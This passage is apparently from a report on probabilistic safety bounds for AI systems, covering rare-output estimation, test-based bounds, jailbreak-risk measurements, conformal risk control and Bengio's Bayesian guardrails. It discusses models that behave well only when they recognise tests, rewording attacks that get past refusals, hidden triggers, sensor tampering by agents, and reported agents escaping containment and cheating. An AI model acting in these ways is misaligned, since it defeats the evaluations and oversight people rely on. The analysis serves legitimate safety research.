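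They picked up to 256 target tokens for each model and type of input, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for random sampling to produce most of the target tokens even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution altered to make the rare output more common, then corrects for the alteration. If an input is made 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence of it counts a thousandth as much. One method changed each token's probability separately, based on how strongly that token pushed the model towards the rare output. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk towards promising inputs, so it could find tokens that produce the rare output only in combination.

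The other two methods do not need to find an input that produces the rare output. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate the probability that the gap closes. The second, quadratic logit decomposition, is closest to a heuristic argument. It records the numbers inside the model just before the final step and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes that the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the target token.

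Wu and Hilton scored each estimate *q* of a true probability *p* with the formula *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the formula punishes false reassurance more heavily. The average scores, where lower is better, were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
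| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the method based on independence lost much of its advantage over a single guess as the models became deeper. Giving the latter more samples helped only up to a point, which shows that the presumption of independence was a source of error. The scores also somewhat overstate how well all the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens, and nobody would know such probabilities for a real catastrophe.

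ARC remains interested in the weaker approach because importance sampling, like a red team, has to find inputs that cause the rare output, which can be impossible. For a standard cryptographic function, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. A search could fail in the same way to find a trigger that someone has hidden in a model. But an estimate that presumes independence could also fail if it does not account for the hidden mechanism.

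Tiny probabilities matter because the inputs a model receives in use may differ from those in the calculation. If no input is more than a million times as likely in use as in the calculation, the probability of harm in use is at most a million times the calculated one. A developer who wants to keep the probability of harm in use below one in a thousand would then need a calculated probability below one in a billion. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing an input distribution wide enough to include any input the model might receive, so that the calculation would also cover a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

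They also suggest training a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. Using a method based on the model's internals would be new, but training could lower that estimate by violating the presumption of independence instead of making the model safer.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a newer sampling method that breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps, each requiring a higher score for the target token. If one in ten inputs passes each of nine successive steps, the event has a probability of one in a billion, but the program only has to sample one-in-ten events. The target is still a single token, which a simple filter could block.

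The harms that people fear from language models involve long answers or plans carried out over many actions. To extend their method to such cases, Wu and Hilton propose using a second model to define the event. For example, a model would count as writing faulty code if GPT-4, prompted to look for bugs, output "yes". This makes the event precise enough to calculate with, but the result would be the probability that GPT-4 reports a bug, which excludes any bugs it fails to detect.

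## Bounds estimated from tests

A developer who cannot calculate a useful bound from a model's weights can still estimate one by running the model many times and counting its failures. This works for models of any size, even if their weights are secret. The result is a statistical confidence bound that applies only to use resembling the tests.

### What a clean record shows

Take the agent that pays a company's suppliers, and let *p* be the unknown probability that it makes an error on an invoice. If the test invoices are independent of each other, the agent gets through *n* of them without an error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high error rate would make a long clean record very unlikely, so the developer can rule out every value of *p* for which this probability is below 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies

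(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is almost equal to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 0.05 when *np* is ln 20, or about 3. After *n* tests without an error, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/*n*. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free tests, and a limit of one in a billion takes about 3 billion. Raising the confidence to 99% only changes the 3 to 4.6.

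If the agent makes one error, the developer uses the probability of at most one error, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting this to 0.05 gives a limit of about 4.7/*n*. With one error in 3,000 tests, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.16%, and the developer would need about 4,700 tests in total, with no further error, to bring it back to 0.1%.

If the developer repairs the fault, the test count must restart at zero, because the repaired agent is a different system. The developer should also choose the number of tests in advance. A tester who checks the limit after every batch and stops as soon as it is low enough has several chances to get a low limit by luck, so the method will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

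### Limits known from software and cars

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software whose probability of failure must be between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. By the 3/*n* rule, a thousand computers would have to run in parallel for about 340 years without a failure to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

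Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid the problem. Reliability growth models predict a program's reliability from how the intervals between failures lengthen as programmers repair faults. These models also turned out to need excessive testing. The other approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and take a vote among the outputs. As with layered safeguards, a very low joint failure rate requires the versions to fail independently. Checking this directly would mean observing how often they fail together, which takes about as long as testing the whole system.

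Littlewood and Strigini (1993) were similarly pessimistic in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They observed that the required reliability was often at or beyond the limit of what engineers could achieve, and even more often beyond what they could demonstrate. The discussions behind the paper began with requirements of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for some safety-critical systems, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011).

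A test without failures is weak evidence that a system will keep running without failure for much longer than the test lasted. Suppose an engineer initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, then watches a system run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is then *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the probability of another 1,000 is only one half. An engineer with good independent reasons to expect a low failure rate can be more confident, but the added confidence comes from those reasons rather than the test.

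In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how many miles a self-driving car would have to cover to show that it was safe. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a car would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take nearly 14 years to cover that distance. Showing that a car is safer than a human driver takes much longer, because enough deaths have to occur to distinguish the two rates. For a car that is 20% safer, it would take more than 5 billion miles. The car's software would change many times before then, and after each change it would be unclear how much of the earlier record still applied.

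Software is cheaper to test than a car, and a developer can run a language model through millions of tests. Testers can therefore establish a failure-rate limit of one in a million for a short task with an automatic check. However, they then depend even more on the tests being representative.

### When use differs from the tests

Suppose one invoice in 1,000 in the payment agent's tests was in a foreign currency. The agent could get every such invoice wrong and still have a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If the company then opens an overseas office and one invoice in ten is foreign, the agent's error rate rises from 0.1% to 10%, even though the agent has not changed.

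This is a distribution shift. As with the rare outputs that Wu and Hilton studied, it can multiply the failure rate by at most *k* if no input is more than *k* times as frequent in use as in testing. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* in testing, *Q*(*x*) its probability in use, and *f*(*x*) the probability that the system fails on it, then

Σ *Q*(*x*) *f*(*x*) ≤ *k* × Σ *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*).

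If *k* is 100, a bound of 0.1% becomes 10%, and the developer would need 300,000 tests without a failure, instead of 3,000, to get back to 0.1%. The inequality gives the worst case, and the actual failure rate could be lower if the system handles the extra inputs well. But a developer who wants to use a smaller factor has to show that it does.

There is no finite *k* for an input that can occur in use but could not occur in testing. Such inputs are common in language, because people constantly write requests that nobody has written before. The developer could sort requests into types and compare how often each type occurs in testing and in use, but the comparison is reliable only if all requests within a type are equally likely to cause a failure. "Questions about medicine" would be a poor type if most of the failures came from questions about doses for infants.

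### Attackers and models that recognise tests

A fraudster who discovers the agent's weakness will send only foreign invoices, and the agent will then fail every time. Testing can bound how common bad inputs are among inputs like those tested, but an attacker needs only one. A lower failure rate does slow attackers who guess at random, since they would need about a million attempts to find an input that occurs once in a million, but real attackers search more cleverly and tell each other what works.

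Even crude guessing can get a language model to answer a harmful request. Levy and Perl cite a study in which small changes of wording or format made leading models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5–20% of the time. If each rewording of a refused request had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 45 of them would have about a 90% chance of getting an answer.

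A model that recognises tests causes a similar problem without any attacker. Suppose a model identifies 90% of its tests as tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes to be real. Its failure rate will be 0.1% in testing and 1% in use. This is a distribution shift with a *k* of 10, because the cases that seem real make up a tenth of the tests but nearly all of those in use. Only about 300 of 3,000 clean tests provide any evidence, and none do if the model recognises every test.

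Evaluators do not know this share. Some models remark in their written reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, but counting these remarks gives only a minimum, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use. This helps most with everyday requests, because there is usually no real record to copy for a test of something like whether an agent would help to seize a power station.

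### A certificate for a stated domain

In response to such problems, Levy and Perl propose certifying only that a system has passed a statistical test for a failure limit, δ, and a domain of disturbances that a public authority fixed beforehand.

The test, called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), makes many randomly disturbed copies of one image. For each copy, it records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer. If these values follow a bell curve, or a standard transformation makes them follow one, the curve gives the probability that a random disturbance raises the confidence in a wrong answer above a set level. An extended version repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

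Assuming a bell curve lets the test give a figure for failures too rare to appear in the sample, but the assumption also makes that figure less certain. A probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the mean. A sample of a few thousand copies contains hardly anything beyond four, so it cannot show whether the curve still fits at six. The added margin covers the random choice of images but not a curve with the wrong shape. The result is therefore an estimate rather than a sound bound, unless somebody proves that the values are normally distributed.

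The reported experiments come from earlier work on the method. Researchers compared RoMA with an exact count on small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons. The two results agreed to within 1%, and RoMA took less than 16 minutes while the exact count took hours. When language models were tested on text with random typing errors, the values often failed the test for a bell curve, and the method's own rules don't allow a certificate in that case. RoMA's estimates of how often the models would keep the right answer were still close, at 94.44% and 93.94% compared with true figures of 94.61% and 93.84%.

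Estimates this accurate are useful for failure rates of a few per cent but of little use for very low ones. The second estimate was too favourable by 0.1 percentage points, a million times the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ that Levy and Perl use in their braking example.

Their formula requires 10¹⁸ samples for such a limit, which is also far more than necessary. By the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule, 4.6 billion tests without a failure would be enough at the same 99% confidence. The formula, Hoeffding's inequality, requires more because it doesn't account for how little a count of rare events varies.

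The certificate covers only inputs within the stated domain. If the authority specified glare and the car drives into heavy snow, the certified rate no longer applies. Levy and Perl want a monitor to detect the change and bring the car to a safe stop. A new version of the software needs a new certificate. The procedure also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so a pedestrian it misses in perfect conditions does not count as a failure. A regulator would have to limit that error rate separately.

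### Harmful replies to a prompt and across a conversation

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so even a single prompt has a failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) estimates this rate from repeated answers with the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives upper and lower limits on the rate for any number of observed failures. At 95% confidence, the method allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so the upper limit after *n* answers with no failures is about 3.7/*n*.

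If no harmful answer appears, the lower limit is zero, which does not help show that the model is dangerous. Nazeri and colleagues therefore also search the tree of possible answers, in which each branch is a choice of the next token. They steer the search towards harmful branches using a direction in the model's internal numbers that they associate with harm. The model provides the probability of every branch, so the probabilities of the harmful answers they find add up to a total that cannot exceed the true probability of harm, even if the steering works badly.

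The same method does not give a practical upper bound, because the researchers would have to find harmless answers that together account for nearly all of the probability, and each long answer accounts for very little of it. For example, an answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, occurs less than once in 30,000 tries.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, applied the Clopper–Pearson method to whole conversations. They took 68 harmful goals, 28 of them concerning chemical or biological weapons and 40 concerning cybercrime, and wrote 100 milder questions around each goal. They then drew conversations from these questions in four ways:

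- random questions, with a one-in-five chance of adding a known jailbreak, a text meant to defeat the model's safety training
- a chain of related questions
- a chain that ends close to the harmful goal
- a chain that moves towards the goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses

For each goal and each way of drawing questions, they held 50 conversations with every model, and GPT-4o judged whether any reply revealed the harmful information. The table gives the median 95% interval for whichever of the four ways produced the highest risk:

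| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 1.3–16.5% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8% | 43.2–71.8% |
| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1% | 65.2–89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 72.1–93.5% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones. The lower limits are strong evidence that several of these models were unsafe. They also reveal failures that single-question tests miss. In 95 of 160 cases on cybercrime, the lower limit for Claude Sonnet 4 was more than five percentage points above its failure rate on single questions. Harmless questions elsewhere in the conversation made refusals less likely, and earlier replies helped the model infer what the user wanted.

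The upper limits are much weaker evidence of safety. With 50 conversations, the upper limit cannot be lower than 7.1%, even if no reply is harmful. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,700 conversations for each goal, with no harmful replies. Nova Premier's low figures came largely from built-in filters that block output, so they apply to the model and its filters together. Amazon makes Nova Premier and employs three of the researchers.

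Each interval applies only to conversations drawn in the stated way from the stated questions, which differ from conversations with real users. The interval also depends on the accuracy of the judge, GPT-4o. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, even a perfectly safe model would appear to fail 1% of the time. If it missed a fifth of the harmful ones, the true failure rate would be a quarter higher than the measured rate.

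A developer might try to calculate the risk of a whole conversation from tests of single turns. If the model replies safely with a probability of at least 99.9% on every turn, whatever came before, the probability that all 100 replies in a 100-turn conversation are safe is at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. This bound falls as the conversation gets longer. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proposes a way to slow the decline. It groups similar stretches of conversation and uses separate bounds for staying within a group and for moving to another, so that one dangerous kind of turn does not determine the bound for all the others. The per-turn probability is still difficult to establish, because it has to hold after any earlier exchange, including one that an attacker has prepared.

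### Controlling the average error

Conformal risk control adjusts a system until its average error is below a chosen limit, whereas the methods described so far measure a system without changing it.

Imagine a medical assistant that gives each of its answers a confidence score and passes the question to a doctor if the score is below a cut-off. The hospital wants the assistant to give a wrong answer to at most 1% of questions. It collects 999 past questions with known answers and lowers the cut-off as far as it can while the assistant makes no more than nine errors on them. The general rule is that

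(errors + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ limit,

and here (9 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) is exactly 1%. The extra error allows for the possibility that the assistant gets the next question wrong. If that question comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to be any one of the 1,000, so its chance of being an error is at most 10 in 1,000. The argument needs no assumption about how the assistant works or whether its confidence scores are any good. Poor scores only mean that it has to pass more questions to the doctor.

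The guarantee holds on average over all questions and over all the sets of past questions that the hospital might have collected. A particular answer may therefore have less than a 99% chance of being right, and the errors may fall mostly on one group. If 5% of the questions concern children, the assistant could be wrong on 10.5% of those and 0.5% of the rest and still meet the limit (0.05 × 10.5% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 1%). The 1% is also a share of all questions, including those the assistant doesn't answer, so an assistant that answers only a tenth of its questions could be wrong in 10% of its answers.

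The hospital can run the procedure separately for children if it has enough past questions about them, but it can never do this for every individual patient. Very low limits require as much data as before. Even with no errors, 999 questions cannot establish a limit below 1 in 1,000, and a limit of one in a billion would take about a billion questions. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to establish when the method can and cannot work for language models.

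### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, then release it to people who send billions. After 900 tests without a failure, the upper bound from the 3/*n* rule is 300 failures in the next 90,000 requests, which is too loose to show whether to expect any. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to answer that question by extrapolation.

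A request that a model refuses may still have a small probability of producing a harmful answer. For some answers, the researchers could read this probability directly from the model's output, without waiting for a failure. They found that the highest probability grew in a fairly regular way as they considered more requests. If the highest probability is 10 to the power −*m*, then *m* tends to shrink by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

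For example, suppose that the worst of 100 requests typically has a one in a million chance of producing the harmful answer (*m* = 6) and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (*m* = 4). Then *m* shrinks by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 requests is *m* = 2.67, or about 1 in 460, and for the worst of 100,000 it is *m* = 1.78, or about 1 in 60. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten most dangerous requests in each test. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect the pattern, but does not guarantee that a particular model follows it.

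Researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used small samples to predict how likely the worst request in a much larger sample was to succeed. When they used 900 requests to make forecasts for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the share was 72% and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

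Most of these experiments measured the probability of a single harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many other words. A smaller test counted any answer containing a key term. In that test, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also applied the method to multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Its predictions of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

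The total risk can be high even if no single request is likely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. A company that looks only for requests that reliably produce harmful answers would miss this risk.

Nazeri and colleagues correctly object that such forecasts come with no guarantee of accuracy, so a company could not use one to show that a risk is below a threshold. The forecasts also assume that test requests come from the same distribution as real ones and that attackers do not learn from the model's replies. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts on samples at most 1,000 times as large as the test, but forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Still, a company can make a forecast before anyone is harmed, and if it predicts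 failures soon after release, that is a good reason to delay. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast from real traffic after release, which would also reduce the problem of distribution shift.

### Adding up the errors for robots and cars

Companies test robots and self-driving cars largely in simulation, since failures there injure nobody. The test then concerns a simulated machine in a simulated world, and both may differ from the real ones. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, deal with this by giving each possible error its own term. They prove that the real failure rate is below a threshold θ if

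observed rate + sampling error + system error + environment error < θ.

The sampling error is the difference between the rate in the sample and the rate that endless simulation would give. The system error comes from differences between the simulated machine and the real one, such as a gripper weaker than its model, and the environment error from differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones.

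He and colleagues mention a threshold of 1 in 10,000 per item for robots that handle objects. Suppose a simulated robot moves 60,000 items without dropping one. The observed rate is zero, and the sampling error is at most 0.5 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If the system error is 0.3 in 10,000 and the environment error is 0.4 in 10,000, the total is 1.2 in 10,000, which exceeds the threshold. Ten times as much simulation would reduce the sampling error to 0.05 in 10,000 and the total to 0.75 in 10,000, which is below the threshold. But if the system and environment errors added up to more than 1 in 10,000, more simulation could not bring the total below the threshold.

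Limits for those two errors are hard to find. If the simulated robot never fails, the combined effect of the two errors is the real failure rate, and measuring it by experiment would take about as many real items as testing the robot directly. The split saves work only if the errors can be limited in some other way, for example from measurements of the gripper and the known physics of friction. He and colleagues suggest estimating the factor *k*, which is how much more frequent each scenario is in reality than in the simulator, but they acknowledge that this is hard when a scenario involves many variables. Their paper is a research plan, and no robot or car has yet received a bound of this kind.

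They also propose combining tests with proof. If engineers can prove that the robot never drops a rigid box, and such boxes are 99% of the items, they only need to test the other 1%. After *n* clean tests on those, the sampling error for all items is at most 0.01 × 3/*n*, so 600 tests give the same bound as 60,000 tests on all items. The proof does not reduce the other two errors. The saving also depends on soft or damaged items making up only 1% of what the robot handles. If they rise to 5% before Christmas, the sampling error is five times as large.

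## Bounds derived from how a predictor is trained

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has proposed designing a training process that is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, whereas tests and proofs examine a system that already exists. The predictor would then estimate how much harm an action would cause before anyone takes it. A separate AI agent could propose the actions, and ordinary code would block any whose estimated harm is too high.

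For this to work, the estimate must not fall below the true risk, even though nobody knows exactly how the world works, and the predictor must not have learned to hide risks. Bengio and his co-authors addressed the first requirement in 2024 and the second in 2026.

### Acting on a cautious theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a system that keeps many theories of the world at once. Each theory gives a probability to everything the system might observe. The system starts with a weight for each theory, called the prior, and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive:

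P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory).

The updated weights are the posterior. If one theory gave the data twice the probability that another did, its weight doubles relative to the other's.

Suppose that an agent wants to open a valve in a chemical plant and that three theories of the plant remain. The numbers are invented:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
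|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 2% | 0.0018 |
| C | 1% | 60% | 0.0060 |

The weighted average chance of harm is 0.87%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would let the agent open the valve. But if theory C is correct, opening the valve has a 60% chance of hurting someone. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the theory with the highest product in the last column. That theory is C in this example, so the guardrail blocks the action.

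Once the true theory has the highest weight, the probability of harm predicted by this cautious theory is an upper bound on the true probability. The cautious theory has the largest product of weight and predicted probability of harm, so its product is at least as large as the true theory's. Since its weight is no larger than the true theory's, its predicted probability must be at least as high.

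If the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source and the true theory's prior is above zero, that theory eventually gains the highest weight and keeps it. The theorem doesn't establish how many observations this takes, so a developer can't tell whether the bound already holds.

An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so they are not independent draws. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. They then rank the theories by weight and keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all heavier theories. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory stays in this set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest harm estimate in the set is then an upper bound on the true risk.

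Suppose each theory in the example started with a prior of one third. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and α must be below 0.0167. With α at 0.015, the set contains A and B but not C, and the bound is 2%. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.0033, which brings C back into the set and raises the bound to 60%.

This looks easier than it is with only three theories. Many Bayesian methods halve a theory's prior for each extra bit in its description. A true theory of only 100 bits, about a dozen letters, would then have a prior of around 10⁻³⁰. To be confident of keeping it, the system would also have to keep any alarming theory with a similarly small weight, and nearly every action would be dangerous according to at least one theory in the set.

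The true theory must also be among the candidates. If no candidate theory of the plant includes a corroded pipe, the posterior concentrates on the theories that fit the data best, and all of them may underestimate the danger.

### A test with an exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tried these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever had ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see. A lever's average payout was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list. There were 1,024 possible lists, each corresponding to one theory. The machine exploded if a payout exceeded a set level, which put the agent's profit in conflict with its safety. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls each.

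With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked a lever and the machine often exploded. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little profit. At intermediate values, it performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a guardrail that averaged the theories.

The theoretical guarantee was also weak at this scale. Each list had a prior of 1 in 1,024, so the theorem guaranteed nothing unless α was below about 0.001. At larger values of α, the estimates exceeded the true risk much more often than the theorem required, but mostly because they were too high for the safer levers. For levers with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

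Even a guardrail that used the true risks allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per pull. Over 25 pulls at that risk, the chance of an explosion is about 93%.

Keeping several theories can help prevent tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor records harm. As long as the sensor works, the two fit the data equally well, and a sufficiently cautious set includes both. If disabling the sensor counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to do so. After a successful attempt, the data would start to favour the second theory, which is wrong.

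Bengio and colleagues left several problems open. Nobody can calculate exact posteriors for a realistic set of theories, so a neural network would have to approximate them, and such a network can make dangerous errors. They also did not explain how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something that can be assigned a probability. The 2026 work proposes a way to train the approximating network.

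### Separating what people say from what is true

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation based in Montreal, in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. Its initial funding was $30 million according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, and $40 million according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design and a mathematical argument for its safety. They worry about implicit agency, meaning goals a system acquires that nobody specified. They see two likely causes in today's training: imitation of human text, which expresses human drives such as self-preservation, and rewards for answers that people approve of.

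In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio discusses recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat at tasks and launched cyberattacks that nobody had requested. *AI Safety* (2026), which places Scientist AI within a wider set of controls, suggests that imitation could also explain why some models break safety rules to protect other AI systems.

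The design begins with a program that converts every source of training data into statements that are either true or false, and marks each one as a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements. Nearly everything else is a communication act, which records who said something, where and when. For example, the dataset would contain the true statement that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, but not the claim itself.

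Whenever the data record that somebody asserted X, the predictor must consider "X is true" as a possible explanation during training and estimate its probability. If a drug lowers blood pressure, that single fact explains trial results, textbook passages and patients' remarks in several languages. Bengio and colleagues expect such facts to explain the data more compactly than a separate account of why each person wrote what they did. A user could then ask whether X is true and get an estimate of that, not just of what people tend to say about X.

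The paper treats this as an assumption. Outside mathematics and measurement, the predictor would rarely see a confirmed example of "X is true", so it could learn to treat the phrase as "most experts say X". Bengio and colleagues propose testing for this with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim. They specify what the program that converts the sources must do, but they have not built it.

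### Training with no reward for effects

The predictor, Q, takes a question *y* and some context *x* and estimates the posterior probability of *y*. It can answer directly or use a second component, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements that might bear on the question, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages over several sets of statements. Training minimises a loss that is zero only when the predictor's answers match the posterior exactly.

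The central rule is that nothing in training may depend on the effects of the predictor's answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. The developer may train the predictor to forecast the consequences of actions, including those of its own answers, but may not reward it, penalise it or choose between two versions of it because of what happened after release. The dataset for a future predictor can still include later events as ordinary records.

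If a company that publishes sales forecasts kept whichever version of its predictor made the most accurate published forecasts, it might end up with one that made self-fulfilling forecasts. Under the rule, the company would choose between versions using only data it had collected before training.

The formal version of the rule applies to futures that are equally likely under the prior. It requires training to proceed in the same way if the labels of two such futures are swapped throughout. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and the predictor's published forecast influences the direction. A predictor that obeyed this symmetry could not steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. It could still steer the number towards zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero unchanged.

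How well this protects against real harms depends on whether those harms have such mirror images, which the paper does not analyse. The rule also applies to the training process, not the finished predictor, which may break the symmetry through ordinary errors. Bengio and colleagues concede that the formal rule is hard to certify by observing a system from outside.

### Withholding dangerous answers

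Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it stays silent. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set limit or more. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of harm. For example, raising a risk from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 increases the log-odds by about 1.1. The same check can apply to an agent's actions. *AI Safety* describes an agent that proposes installing a software patch and can proceed only if the predicted risks are below thresholds fixed beforehand.

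For small risks, a limit on the increase in log-odds is a limit on the percentage increase in risk. A limit of 0.1 would let an answer raise either a one-in-a-billion risk or a 1% risk by about a tenth, but the second increase would add ten million times as much risk. The comparison also assumes that giving no answer is safe, which may be false for a system that advises ambulance crews.

Small increases can also accumulate. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the effects added up, the odds would grow about 22,000-fold, raising a risk of one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole period of use, which they acknowledge could be exceeded even if every answer stays within its own limit.

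### The bound on a dangerous result

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than the overall limit, compared with never answering. The posterior determines the size of this increase.

To state the theorem, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands, so that the predictors in each band have almost the same loss. The bound has two factors:

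- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' weights are random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band, at any step.

Theorem 5.26 then says that at every step of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. In any band, the dangerous share was at most R_shell before training, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell afterwards. The chance of a dangerous predictor is the average of these shares after training, weighted by how likely training is to end up in each band, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

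As an example with invented numbers, if one random predictor in 10¹² is dangerous (R_shell = 10⁻¹²) and training makes dangerous predictors up to 1,000 times more common (C_bad = 10³), the chance that training produces one is at most 10⁻⁹. If C_bad is 10¹² instead, the bound is 100%, which is vacuous.

The theorem requires a finite C_bad that works for every band and every step. It also requires that training never produce a predictor that had zero probability at the start. These conditions are weak. A share cannot exceed 100%, so some finite C_bad always exists if there are finitely many bands. The bound is informative only if C_bad is much smaller than 1 ÷ R_shell, which the theorem does not establish.

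The bound also does not limit the probability of harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the harm has a one in a million chance without the system and that the overall limit allows its odds to double. A predictor that is not dangerous by this definition could still raise the chance to two in a million, which is 2,000 times the 10⁻⁹ in the example.

The claims in the argument have very different support:

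| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if the condition on C_bad holds |
| R_shell is small | Argued for, not measured |
| C_bad is small | Argued for, not measured |
| The predictor comes close to the posterior with enough computation | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| A guardrail based on the exact posterior would keep the total risk within the limit | Assumed, and to be checked for each use |

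Bengio and colleagues state that neither factor can be calculated directly in practice.

### Why the two factors might be small

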